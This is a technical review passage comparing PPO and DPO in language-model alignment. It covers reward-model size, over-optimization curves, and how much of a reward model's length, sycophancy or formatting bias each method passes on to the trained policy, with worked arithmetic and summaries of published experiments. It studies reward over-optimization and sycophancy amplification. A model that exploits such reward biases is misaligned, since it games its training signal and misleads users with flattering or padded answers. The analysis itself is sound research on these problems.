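Variance also depends on the policy, since it reflects only the responses the policy is likely to give. When Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several starting policies, the best reward model differed from one policy to another. *RewardBench 2* similarly found that some of its highest-scoring reward models often failed to help when they had been built from a different starting model than the policy.

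Unlike PPO, best-of-$n$ sampling uses only the ranking of responses, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. A larger reward model could rank responses much better and greatly improve best-of-16, yet do little for PPO. Whether this happened with the 70B models is unknown because Ivison and colleagues did not report the models' reward variance. Their PPO code also rescales the advantages in every batch, which would offset a uniform narrowing of the reward scores.

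### Reward-model size and over-optimization

The expectation that larger reward models help goes back to Gao and colleagues in 2022. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 comparisons labelled by a 6-billion-parameter gold model. They then used PPO without a KL penalty to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy.

In their formula for the gold score, $d\,(a-b\log d)$ with $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the coefficient $a$ was about the same for every proxy, while $b$ shrank steadily as proxies grew. Setting the slope of the curve to zero shows where the gold score peaks and how high it gets:

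$$d_{\text{peak}}=e^{a/b-1},\qquad R_{\text{peak}}=b\,e^{a/b-1}$$

For example, let $a=1$. Reducing $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves it from a KL divergence of about 7 to about 20. A policy that stopped at the old KL divergence would score 1.63, which is less than two-thirds of the possible gain. A developer who switches to a larger reward model may therefore have to let the policy move further to get the full benefit. Ivison and colleagues' results with different values of $\beta$ fit this prediction.

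With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance, so a larger model did not make up for a lack of data.

Aouad and colleagues revisited the question in September 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Their law, in which both the KL divergence and the number of comparisons limit the gain, fitted well at all three proxy sizes. They optimised with best-of-$n$ sampling and by reweighting the starting policy's responses according to their scores, so they did not test PPO.

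The theoretical ceiling holds no matter how the reward model is fitted, so a larger reward model would be able to approach the ceiling but not raise it. Increasing the number of relevant comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 would raise the ceiling by only about 11%. However, the proof assumes that nothing is known about a response until it appears in a comparison. Pretraining already gives a large model a good deal of information about what makes an answer correct, and this information may be much of the reason to use one.

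The same formula describes over-optimization in DPO, but according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a quadratic curve in $d$ fits about as well. The rise and fall in quality is therefore better established than the exact shape of the curve.

### DPO with a large labeller

Ivison and colleagues recommend PPO with a large reward model. Their best PPO policy scored 62.8 and DPO scored 61.0 on the same preference data, but DPO learned from the original labels and got nothing from the 70B model. Crediting the extra gain to PPO would require the difference

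$$\big(\text{PPO}_{70\text{B}}-\text{PPO}_{13\text{B}}\big)-\big(\text{DPO}_{70\text{B}}-\text{DPO}_{13\text{B}}\big),$$

where the subscript gives the size of the reward model that scores PPO's samples or labels DPO's pairs. The first bracket is 0.6, and the second is unknown. If DPO also gained 0.6 points, PPO's lead would stay at 1.2.

Having the two reward models label the same new responses would be a better test than having them relabel the UltraFeedback pairs, because both were trained on the UltraFeedback labels and would tend to reproduce them. No published study appears to have trained both PPO and DPO with a small and a large version of the same reward model, but several cover part of the comparison.

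The most informative study for DPO is *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). They sampled 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for each of 8,000 prompts and used nine reward models to label pairs of responses. They then trained a separate DPO policy on each set of labels, and Chatbot Arena users compared the policies in 12,190 blind votes. Three reward model families were tested at two sizes. The table gives the ratings of the resulting policies, with 95% confidence intervals.

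| Reward-model family | Smaller labeller | Larger labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Athene | 8B: 1209 (1199–1219) | 70B: 1216 (1206–1226) |
| InternLM2 | 7B: 1204 (1194–1212) | 20B: 1173 (1163–1182) |
| Skywork | 8B: 1176 (1166–1185) | 27B: 1173 (1163–1182) |

The starting model had a rating of 1178. The larger Athene reward model picked the correct answer in 69% of test pairs, against 62% for the smaller one. But the policies trained with them differed by only 7 rating points, which on the usual scale means the better policy would win about 51% of votes against the other. As with PPO, a much better reward model barely improved the policy. In the InternLM2 family, the larger labeller gave a worse result. Models in a family may differ in more than size, so these comparisons are less controlled than the one by Ivison and colleagues.

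A reward model's accuracy in predicting human preferences was the best predictor of how well its DPO policy performed, as expected if DPO uses only the ranking of each pair. Frick and colleagues caution that PPO may need different qualities in a reward model.

In the experiments by Frick and colleagues, human voters gave the policy trained on labels from the largest reward model, the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, a rating of 1172, no better than the starting model. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, DPO with labels from Nemotron's 340B reward model won at least 70% of comparisons with the starting policy, but the reward model also judged those comparisons. The starting models differed too, but the contrast is a reason not to treat a reward model's scores for a policy trained on its own labels as evidence of quality.

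Sun and colleagues tried smaller, fitted reward models only with their online methods. The reward model fitted for the 70B policy also had 70 billion parameters, so size alone did not prevent the over-optimization they found.

A stronger labeller can also change a policy's style. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a policy trained with DPO on GPT-4o's labels did worse on AlpacaEval 2 than one trained with DPO on labels from a simple rule based on model size. The first policy probably did worse because its answers were about 200 characters longer, which the benchmark's length correction penalises.

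*RS-DPO* (2024) varied reward model quality for both PPO and its own DPO-based method, in which a reward model selects pairs from sampled responses before DPO training. It compared two reward models with the same architecture, trained on different amounts of preference data. With Llama 2 7B as the base model, RS-DPO did better than PPO with both reward models, but the stronger one narrowed the gap because it helped PPO more.

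## In principle, how much of a reward model's bias should each method inherit?

In theory, we can calculate exactly how much of the reward model's bias PPO's target policy inherits. DPO has the same target only if the preference labels reflect the size of the bias as well as its direction. Otherwise, DPO can inherit more or less bias than PPO.

### A score made of quality and bias

Suppose a reward model's score has two parts,

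$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + b\,f(x,y)$$

where $q$ is the quality of the response, $f$ is 1 if the response has some feature, such as being long, and 0 if it doesn't, and $b$ is the scorer bias. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective scales each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. For a long and a short answer of equal quality, this gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{long})}{\pi^*(\text{short})} = e^{b/\beta}\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{long})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{short})}$$

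The bias therefore multiplies the odds of a long answer by $e^{b/\beta}$.

Let the reference policy write long and short answers equally often, and let $\beta = 0.1$. With $b = 0.2$, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4 and the long share goes from 50% to 88%. With $b = 0.02$, the factor is 1.22 and the long share is 55%. (This example and the other worked examples in this section are illustrative arithmetic, not results from a published experiment.)

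A bias of 0.2 would be hard to notice in the scorer's judgements. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the long answer would win only 55% of comparisons with an equally good short one, yet the optimal policy writes it 88% of the time. The policy amplifies the bias because the KL penalty is weak. Halving $\beta$ to 0.05 would raise the long answer's share to 98%.

The formula also covers answers that differ in quality. Adding $b$ to the score of every long answer multiplies the total odds of a long answer by $e^{b/\beta}$, whatever those odds would have been without the bias. At the optimum, each unit of $b$ therefore adds $1/\beta$ to the log-odds of a long answer.

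The effect in percentage points depends on how common the feature was initially. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a closely related result for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken views. The shift scales with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the starting policy's rate of sycophantic answers, and the paper concludes that amplification nearly disappears when that policy is confident in its own knowledge. This holds only when $b/\beta$ is moderate. If 1% of the reference policy's answers have the feature, $b = 0.2$ raises the share to 7%, but $b = 0.5$ raises it to 60%.

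Matching two policies on KL divergence does little to equalise the bias they inherit. Raising the share of long answers from 50% to 88% requires a KL divergence of only 0.33, and raising it to 100% requires 0.69. The summarisation policies of Song and colleagues had KL divergences of 27 to 45, so with two policies at the same distance from the reference, one could easily have inherited all of the bias and the other none.

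### DPO with randomly drawn labels

Now let the same scorer label pairs for DPO, and draw each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. When a long and a short answer are equally good, the long one wins with probability $\sigma(b)$, which is 55% for $b = 0.2$ and 50.5% for $b = 0.02$. Let $g$ be the policy's log-ratio for the long answer minus its log-ratio for the short one. The average DPO loss on such pairs is

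$$-\sigma(b)\log\sigma(\beta g) - \big(1-\sigma(b)\big)\log\sigma(-\beta g)$$

DPO's loss is lowest when $\beta g = b$. The odds of a long answer then rise by a factor of $e^{b/\beta}$, and DPO ends at the same 88% and 55% as PPO. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

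The result holds only if the pairs compare every type of response, training reaches the minimum, and there are many labels. A win rate of 50.5% is two standard errors above one half only after about 40,000 comparisons of long with short answers, while a win rate of 55% needs about 400. Dividing by $\beta$ magnifies any error. With 1,000 such comparisons and $b = 0.02$, an error of one standard error in either direction would put the long share at 39% or 70%. PPO avoids this noise because it trains on the scores themselves.

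Real datasets also tend to contain each pair only once. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that a response with a true win rate of 80% can easily win all of a few comparisons, and DPO then treats it as certain to win. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyses the extreme case, in which no response appears in two pairs and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Every policy that minimises the DPO loss then makes the chosen response infinitely more likely than the rejected one, for any $\beta$ above zero. A larger $\beta$ can only slow the approach to that solution.

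Random labels therefore pass on the right amount of bias only if the policy learns a general tendency from many pairs. A policy that memorises the label on each pair loses the information in the win rate. Large policies can memorise labels this way. Zhang, Zhou and Cai found that a DPO policy memorised randomly assigned labels in three passes over the data.

### When the higher score always wins

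Lanchantin et al. and Sun et al. always used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one in their shared-scorer experiments. A long answer therefore always beats an equally good short one, however small the scorer's length bias. Scorers with $b = 0.2$ and $b = 0.02$ produce identical labels for these pairs, so DPO can't reflect the difference in their bias.

The loss on each of these pairs is $\log(1 + e^{-\beta g})$, which keeps falling as $g$ grows. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that when one response always wins, the optimal policy never gives the other, whatever the strength of the KL penalty. What the trained policy does then depends on when training stops. With $\beta = 0.1$, it would pass through these stages:

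| Implicit reward gap, $\beta g$ | Long share | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 0.02 | 55% | 0.683 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 0.598 |
| 0.5 | 99.3% | 0.474 |
| 1 | 99.995% | 0.313 |

DPO's loss is still high when it passes the shares that PPO would reach for the two biases. At a share of 88%, the weight in DPO's gradient has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.45, so training has no natural stopping point there.

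Stopping early affects PPO differently. If PPO followed the exact gradient of its objective, the log-odds would change at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)(b - \beta g)$, where $p$ is the current share of long responses. At the start, a bias of 0.02 would change the log-odds a tenth as fast as a bias of 0.2, and the rate would fall to zero at $\beta g = b$. A PPO run that stops early therefore inherits less bias than the formula predicts, but still inherits more from the more biased scorer.

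PPO loses this sensitivity only when the KL penalty vanishes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes the result as preference collapse, in which the optimal policy gives only the highest-scoring response. Any positive bias would then decide between two equally good answers. DPO approaches the same outcome when the higher-scoring response is always preferred.

Online DPO has the same endpoint but slows down as the policy's answers become mostly long, because fewer random pairs contain both a long and a short answer. The share of such pairs is 50% when half the answers are long, 21% when 88% are long, and about 1% when 99.3% are long. Selecting the best and worst of several samples offsets this. If the policy writes eight equally good answers to a prompt, each as likely to be long as short, the selected pair has a 99% chance of containing one of each.

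Changing the loss can give offline training a finite target. IPO, the squared loss proposed by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, stops at $\beta g = 0.5$. That gives 99.3% long answers for either value of $b$, so IPO limits the bias but doesn't reproduce its size. Fisch and colleagues instead train the policy to match the difference between the two scores, using a squared loss like the one Sun and colleagues tested. For an equally good long and short answer, this loss reaches its minimum at $\beta g = b$, which restores the 88% and 55%. Fisch and colleagues prove that with pairs covering every possible response, it leads to the same optimal policy as RLHF. So an offline method can inherit exactly as much bias as PPO should, provided it learns from the size of the score difference. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) similarly argues that standard DPO ignores how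 much human judgements vary.

### Quality differences can reveal the size of the bias

Always labeling the higher-scoring response as preferred removes information about the size of the reward model's bias. Differences in quality can partly restore it, since few real pairs are exact ties. A small bias changes the labels only of pairs close in quality, and a larger bias changes more labels.

Suppose long and short answers have the same distribution of quality, and the quality gap between two random answers follows a normal distribution centred on zero. Suppose also that the policy can learn about length but can't predict quality. DPO then settles at a finite long share that depends on how widely quality varies:

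| Standard deviation of the quality gap | DPO's long share, $b = 0.2$ | DPO's long share, $b = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | approaches 100% | approaches 100% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 65% |
| 1 | 96% | 58% |
| 2 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 69% | 52% |

PPO's optimum is 88% or 55% in every row. DPO inherits more than PPO when the standard deviation is below about 1.6 and less above that. A policy that could also predict quality perfectly could predict every label, and the result would again depend on when training stops.

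This suggests that leaving out near-ties should reduce the bias DPO inherits from always-higher labels. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, tested a related kind of selection for a different purpose. They ranked prompts by how much win probabilities vary across pairs of sampled responses, and argued that prompts with little variation produce only small DPO updates. Training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts worked better than training on all of them. This filter would remove many of the comparisons that a small bias decides, but it could also keep prompts where a large bias creates the variation. Its effect on inherited bias would therefore need a separate test.

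### Features that the pairs never vary

The methods differ most when no preference pair contains answers that differ in the biased feature. If every pair contains two long answers or two short ones, the bias adds the same amount to both scores and cancels. The labels then contain no information about the bias, and the DPO loss does not determine the balance between long and short answers, much as it did not constrain the unseen response in Xu and colleagues' counterexample.

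That balance can still change. For example, a policy might give two long and two short answers a 25% probability each, with a separate logit for each answer, and train on a single pair that prefers one long answer to the other. If training raises the preferred answer's logit by 2 and lowers the other long answer's by 2, long answers go from 50% to 79% of the policy's output, even though no label compared a long answer with a short one. A second pair that preferred one short answer to the other would bring that share back down, so the result depends on how many pairs each group has.

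PPO can pick up a reward model's bias even if no preference pair reveals it, because the reward model scores whatever the policy generates. This requires the policy to produce the favored feature during sampling, so PPO may miss a bias toward a feature that the starting policy rarely shows. PPO can also pick up biases that appear only in responses unlike the reward model's training data, where offline DPO would have had no labels to learn them from.

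In theory, then, either method could inherit more bias. DPO should inherit more than PPO when the answers are close in quality, the higher-scoring answer is always labeled as preferred and training is long. It should inherit less when training stops early, when the answers in a pair rarely differ in the biased feature or when quality varies widely in ways the policy can't predict. Which method inherits more could also differ between features within the same pair of training runs.

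### Length growth that labels may not explain

A policy can also acquire a bias that the scorer doesn't have. Length is the main example, because DPO often makes responses much longer than those in its training data. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, studied this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Chosen and rejected responses averaged 79.6 and 75.7 tokens on HH-RLHF, and 37.9 and 35.2 on TL;DR. The DPO policies wrote responses about twice as long, and a smaller $\beta$ made them longer still.

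Inheritance could explain much of such a large increase from such a small difference. Suppose the score rises by $c$ per token, labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and response lengths for a given prompt are normally distributed with variance $v$. For small $c$, chosen responses are longer than rejected ones by $D = cv$ tokens on average. The optimal policy's responses are longer than the reference policy's by an average of $cv/\beta$, or $D/\beta$.

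With $\beta = 0.1$, the 3.9-token difference on HH-RLHF becomes 39 extra tokens, an increase of about half. With $\beta = 0.05$, it becomes 78, which doubles the length. The 2.7-token difference on TL;DR becomes 27 extra tokens at $\beta = 0.1$, an increase of about three-quarters. These figures are rough because real lengths are far from normally distributed. They also include any genuine preference for longer answers as part of the inherited effect.

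Park and colleagues conclude instead that the implicit reward goes wrong on unfamiliar text, as an ordinary reward model does under PPO. They found that the implicit reward had little correlation with length on the stored responses, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the policy's own responses. Part of that correlation would appear even if training never favoured length. For text sampled from the policy, the average log-ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so the total tends to grow with every extra token.

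In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) attribute DPO's length bias to the way it sums log-ratios over all the tokens in a response. They argue that this gives a long chosen response an inflated implicit reward and more influence on training, while a short chosen response gets too little reward.

The direction of this effect depends on whether the tokens have become more or less likely. In the table below, each token's log-ratio is either +0.01 or −0.01, and each entry is the chosen total minus the rejected total.

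| Change in token probabilities | 300 tokens chosen, 100 rejected | 100 tokens chosen, 300 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses more likely | +2 | −2 |
| Chosen more likely, rejected less likely | +4 | +4 |
| Both responses less likely | −2 | +2 |

Only the first row fits Lu and colleagues' account. Chosen and rejected responses often both become less likely during DPO training, as in the third row. A larger total also reduces a pair's weight in the DPO gradient, which weakens the claim that inflated rewards have more influence. Longer chosen responses contribute more tokens to the update, so length could still have an effect, but summation alone doesn't determine its direction.

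Their experiments give better evidence than the argument. They trained the 13-billion-parameter TÜLU 2 model on two subsets of UltraFeedback, each with 27,000 pairs. The chosen response was always longer in one subset and always shorter in the other. DPO averaged 51.0 on five benchmarks after training on the long-chosen subset and 40.6 after training on the short-chosen one. Training on the short-chosen subset also favors short answers, so this gap can't be attributed to the loss alone. Their modified loss, SamPO, uses the same number of randomly sampled tokens from both responses, and it averaged 49.7 after training on the short-chosen subset. Since the pairs and labels were the same, the loss must account for most of DPO's poor result there.

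The effect on length is less consistent:

| Model and training data | Before training | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TÜLU 2 13B, UltraFeedback | 262 tokens | 372 | 339 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, UltraFeedback | 421 | 422 | 375 |
| Pythia 2.8B, HH-RLHF | not given | 250 | 113 |
| Pythia 2.8B, TL;DR | not given | 54 | 70 |

SamPO removed 33 of the 110 tokens that DPO added to TÜLU 2's responses. On TL;DR, SamPO's responses were longer than DPO's. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that DPO's training is sensitive to length, and reports that a modified loss shortens outputs by 10% to 40%. Shorter outputs don't show that DPO's loss caused the extra length, because a modified loss may also suppress a preference for length that was in the labels.

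PPO's KL penalty adds up over tokens, so PPO also depends on response length, although Lu and colleagues call this dependence a drawback unique to DPO because a reward model gives each response a single number. Summing over tokens is correct in both methods, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The sum creates no length bias at the exact optimum, so any bias it does create must come from training that stops short of the optimum. Averaging over tokens instead would change the optimum.

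An experimenter who knows which feature is biased can also correct the reward. Park and colleagues subtract a fixed amount per token from the reward, which adds a length term to the DPO loss when they derive it. With $\beta = 0.05$, the corrected policies matched the average length of ordinary DPO policies trained with $\beta = 0.5$, but had higher KL divergence and win rates up to about 20% higher. The correction works the same way whether the extra length came from the labels or from the loss, so its success doesn't show which was the source. To find the source, an experimenter would have to train with a scorer that has no length bias and check whether responses still grow longer without getting better.

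## What do the experiments show about inherited bias, and what can they not show?

The closest measurements conflict on which method inherits more bias. PPO lengthened a model's responses more than DPO did on three datasets whose labels favoured longer responses, but DPO lengthened them more on artificial tasks where only length counted. None of these experiments varied the bias of one scorer and trained models on it with both methods, so they do not measure bias transfer.

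### Response length after PPO and DPO

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues studied why RLHF makes responses longer. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT (human judgements of answers to general questions), Stack (technical answers ranked by votes) and RLCD (synthetic dialogue pairs). For PPO, they fitted a reward model to each dataset. An appendix adds DPO runs in the same three settings. The table gives average response lengths in tokens.

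| Dataset | Pairs in which the longer response won | Before training | After DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 | 164 | 230 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 203 | 248 | 257 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 | 68 | 94 |

PPO added about twice as many tokens as DPO on WebGPT and almost four times as many on RLCD. The gap on Stack is small, but a limit of about 256 tokens per response would have hidden any further growth under PPO.

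Some of the length growth reported for PPO on WebGPT may have come from the policy failing to learn when to stop. PPO's training runs on this dataset used a maximum length of 156 tokens, so the reward model apparently never scored responses as long as those the policy generated in testing.

DPO may also have learned less overall. Its implicit reward ranked 57% of WebGPT pairs correctly, compared with 62% for the reward model, and was also less accurate on the other two datasets. The appendix gives no KL divergence or win rate for the DPO runs. A smaller increase in length could therefore mean that DPO inherited less of the bias, or just that it changed the policy less.

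On WebGPT, PPO lengthened outputs more than DPO did, but a stronger KL penalty reversed that order. When Singhal and colleagues tripled PPO's KL coefficient, its average output length fell from 230 tokens to 120. PPO then added only 20 tokens to the starting model's average, while DPO had added 64. On RLCD, the same change barely affected PPO's average length, which went from 94 tokens to 97.

Wang and colleagues' comparison on Llama 3.1 70B, described earlier, also ended with longer responses under PPO than under DPO.

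Tajwar and colleagues found evidence for the opposite in their artificial length tasks, where DPO moved further than PPO toward the rewarded length on Min Length. This reward consists entirely of a length bias and doesn't measure quality, so the result may not apply to an otherwise good scorer with a slight bias.

Singhal and colleagues also trained 13-billion-parameter reward models, which were slightly more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter ones. They didn't report response lengths for policies trained with the larger reward models, so this experiment doesn't show whether a larger reward model passes less length bias on to the policy.

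### Changing the reward model's preference for length

Singhal and colleagues estimated how much of PPO's improvement came from length by sorting responses into 20-token length bands and comparing scores within each band before and after training. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain in reward remained within bands, so PPO had raised the score almost entirely by shifting to longer responses. The figure was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. They did not repeat this analysis for DPO.

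They then changed how they trained the reward model and ran PPO again. One version added pairs in which the rejected response answered a different prompt. Another used only about half of the pairs, selected by how confidently an earlier reward model had ranked them. A third balanced the data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often. The correlation in the table is between score and length among eight responses to the same prompt.

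| Reward model's training data | WebGPT: correlation, PPO length | Stack: correlation, PPO length | RLCD: correlation, PPO length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 0.72, 230 | 0.55, 257 | 0.67, 94 |
| With mismatched pairs added | 0.35, 139 | 0.37, 256 | 0.43, 112 |
| Selected half | 0.67, 141 | 0.31, 244 | 0.57, 97 |
| Balanced by length | −0.13, not given | −0.09, 148 | 0.62, 82 |

On Stack, PPO's responses got shorter as the correlation fell. On RLCD, the reward model with the lowest correlation produced the longest responses.

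The correlation between length and score is a poor measure of how much bias PPO can inherit. It equals the rise in score per token, multiplied by the standard deviation of length and divided by the standard deviation of score. Halving every score leaves the correlation unchanged but halves PPO's reward for each extra token. The reward models also differed in accuracy, so the runs differed in more than length bias.

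In the balanced RLCD data, longer responses did not win more often than shorter ones, yet the reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with length. Comparing PPO and DPO on these shared labels can therefore mislead, because PPO would train on the reward model's preference for length while DPO would train on the balanced labels. The DPO runs used only the original data, so they don't show whether DPO would have avoided the bias on the balanced pairs.

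PPO doesn't seem to lengthen responses automatically. In a separate test with a reward model for harmlessness, whose scores tended to fall with length, PPO did not make responses longer. There was no equivalent test for DPO.

### Correcting length bias under both methods

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of correction to both PPO and DPO. Its method, DIR, trains a small classifier alongside the reward model. The classifier uses the reward model's internal vectors to predict whether the chosen response is longer than the rejected one, and training penalizes the reward model when those vectors make the prediction easy.

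On RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, DIR reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.53 to 0.47. Most of the correlation remained, though some of it may be legitimate, since a longer answer can be better.

| Training | Average length without DIR | Average length with DIR |
|---|---|---|
| PPO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 754 tokens | 679 tokens |
| DPO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 701 | 685 |
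| DPO on a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 437 | 405 |

From the same starting model, responses were 10% shorter with DIR under PPO and 2% shorter under DPO. The two results aren't comparable, so they don't show that PPO is more sensitive to a scorer's length bias.

The paper calls the 754-token policy the "original baseline", which could mean either the starting model or a policy trained with an uncorrected reward model. If it was the starting model, the 75-token fall includes every effect of PPO training. A policy trained with ALBM, another length-corrected reward model, averaged 722 tokens, 43 more than the policy trained with DIR.

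The PPO runs used the DIR reward model, but the DPO runs didn't. For DPO, Li and colleagues trained on a different dataset, intended to make responses more human-like, and added the DIR penalty directly to the loss. The penalty changed how the policy learned from the labels but left the labels, and any bias in them, unchanged.

In the data used to train PPO's reward model, chosen responses were shorter on average than rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, counting the prompt). Yet an ordinary reward model trained on these pairs gave longer responses higher scores on RM-Bench. If the model also favored longer responses to the same prompt, PPO could lengthen a policy's responses while DPO, trained on the same pairs, shortened them.

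### Planting a known bias

Li and colleagues also planted biases of known strength in preference data, but trained only reward models on it. To imitate sycophancy, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to one response in some of the pairs and varied how often that response was the chosen one. They then added the phrase to the worse response in each test pair. The table shows the resulting change, in percentage points, in the accuracy of an ordinary reward model.

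| Pairs containing the phrase | Phrase in the chosen response 30% of the time | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +5.5 | −0.8 | −2.1 |
| 40% | +2.9 | −2.2 | −1.8 |
| 80% | +8.4 | −1.0 | −6.7 |

When the phrase usually marked the rejected response in training, adding it to the worse test response made the right answer easier to pick. When it usually marked the chosen response, the same addition made mistakes more likely. The effect was largest when 80% of training pairs contained the phrase, but it didn't follow a regular pattern at lower percentages.

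A second experiment planted a preference for formatting in a dataset of about 71,600 pairs. In roughly 500 of the training pairs (0.7%), the chosen response was a bold copy of the rejected one, and in roughly 1,000 others (1.4%), the chosen response was formatted as a list. An ordinary reward model trained on this data scored the bold version higher 89% of the time and the list version higher 92.5% of the time, compared with 49% and 52.5% without the planted pairs.

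These win rates show how often the formatted version scored higher, but not by how much, which would matter for PPO. The dataset would be a good test of the two methods, but Li and colleagues report no policies trained on it.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted a penalty of 0, 0.04 or 0.08 per token from a reward model's score, which amounts to planting a known bias toward short responses. They then used the penalized score to train Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO, with four runs at each penalty strength. The average response length fell from 204 tokens without the penalty to 170 with the strongest one.

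Average length probably fell much less than it would under exact optimization. With $\beta = 0.02$, a penalty of 0.08 per token should divide a response's odds by $e^4$, or about 55, for every extra token. If lengths for a given prompt follow a normal distribution with variance $v$, the average should fall by $4v$ tokens. A fall of 34 tokens would then require a standard deviation of only about three tokens, which is implausibly small for responses of this length. GRPO often divides rewards by their spread, which would weaken the penalty, but the spread would have to be very large to account for the difference. The formula for the optimal policy therefore predicts the direction of inherited bias better than its size in a real training run.

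### Biases that move to another feature

The length penalty also had unintended effects. As it increased, the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also predicted less well whether its answers were correct. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. When Lamparth and colleagues trained without the penalty, neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy changed, so the penalty probably caused these effects.

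They call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias in the reward redirects training toward another feature. The reason here may be that hedging takes extra words, so a policy that shortens its answers by dropping qualifications will sound more certain.

A simplified version of their model shows how large the side effect can be. Suppose length and some other feature are normally distributed in the reference policy's responses, each with a standard deviation of 1 and with a correlation of $\rho$ between them. If the scorer has a linear bias $a$ toward length, the optimal policy shifts

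$$\text{average length by } \frac{a}{\beta}, \qquad \text{the average of the other feature by } \frac{\rho a}{\beta}$$

With $a = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\rho = -0.5$, removing the length bias shortens responses by two standard deviations and increases the other feature by one, even though the scorer's direct weight on that feature hasn't changed.

Sycophancy can be linked to length in real responses. Among 14,375 responses from eight models to posts by people who had behaved badly, those that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the prompt. A scorer that rewards brevity could therefore encourage sycophancy even if it doesn't reward sycophancy directly. In the GRPO experiment, though, the length penalty had no statistically significant effect on sycophancy.

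The same problem makes it hard to predict a policy's bias by testing the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a reward model can give identical results on a fixed test set and still lead to improvement, substitution or harm, depending on the starting policy. Their theory also covers DPO's implicit reward, but they demonstrated substitution only with GRPO.

The measured length bias also depends on whether the test pools responses to different prompts or compares responses to the same prompt. In the pooled test, one published correction reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length on AlpacaEval from 0.32 to 0.04. But only score differences within a prompt affect the optimal policy, and within prompts, four of the five reward models favoured shorter responses after the correction. For three of those four, the correlation with length was stronger than it had been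 before.

### Why the main comparisons leave the question open

Even a careful comparison between PPO and DPO can't measure bias transfer if the scorer's bias stays the same throughout. Suppose that for a given method,

$$\text{change in the feature} = S + Tb,$$

where $b$ is the scorer's bias, $T$ is the transfer from scorer to policy, and $S$ is whatever the method would do to the feature with an unbiased scorer. A single training run gives only the total. On WebGPT, DPO's 64 extra tokens could all come from the labels' preference for length, or they could all be a side effect of the loss. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, $S$ was apparently large enough to reverse the expected direction.

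Benchmark averages are no substitute for measuring the feature. A policy can write much longer answers without losing accuracy on a multiple-choice test. In the GRPO experiment, the score on one factual test fell by 15 points while the score on another stayed the same.

A policy's win rate can rise because the policy inherits a bias that the judge shares, and the win rate can't show how much of the increase came from that bias. When Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on response length, PPO's win rate over the starting model, as judged by OpenAI models, was 56% on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD. With the learned reward model, it was 58% and 63%. The judges may have been biased towards longer responses too, but this can't be the whole explanation, because choosing the longest of eight responses gave win rates of only 48% and 52%.

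Differences in KL divergence are also a problem, as PPO's results with the stronger penalty showed on WebGPT. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that DPO over-optimizes too, so its KL divergence also has to be taken into account. A single checkpoint from each method gives only one point on that method's curve against KL divergence. Tang and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting whole curves, but they don't include PPO, and their curves show the gold model's judgement instead of a particular bias.

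In many studies, the two methods also learn from different scorers. *BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) compares PPO, GRPO and DPO on social bias. PPO and GRPO used a reward model trained to detect biased text, while DPO, run with the IPO loss, learned from ready-made favourable and unfavourable responses, so the comparison does not directly address inherited bias.

| Measure | Starting model | DPO arm (IPO) | PPO | GRPO |
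|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity on BOLD prompts (lower is better) | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.014 |
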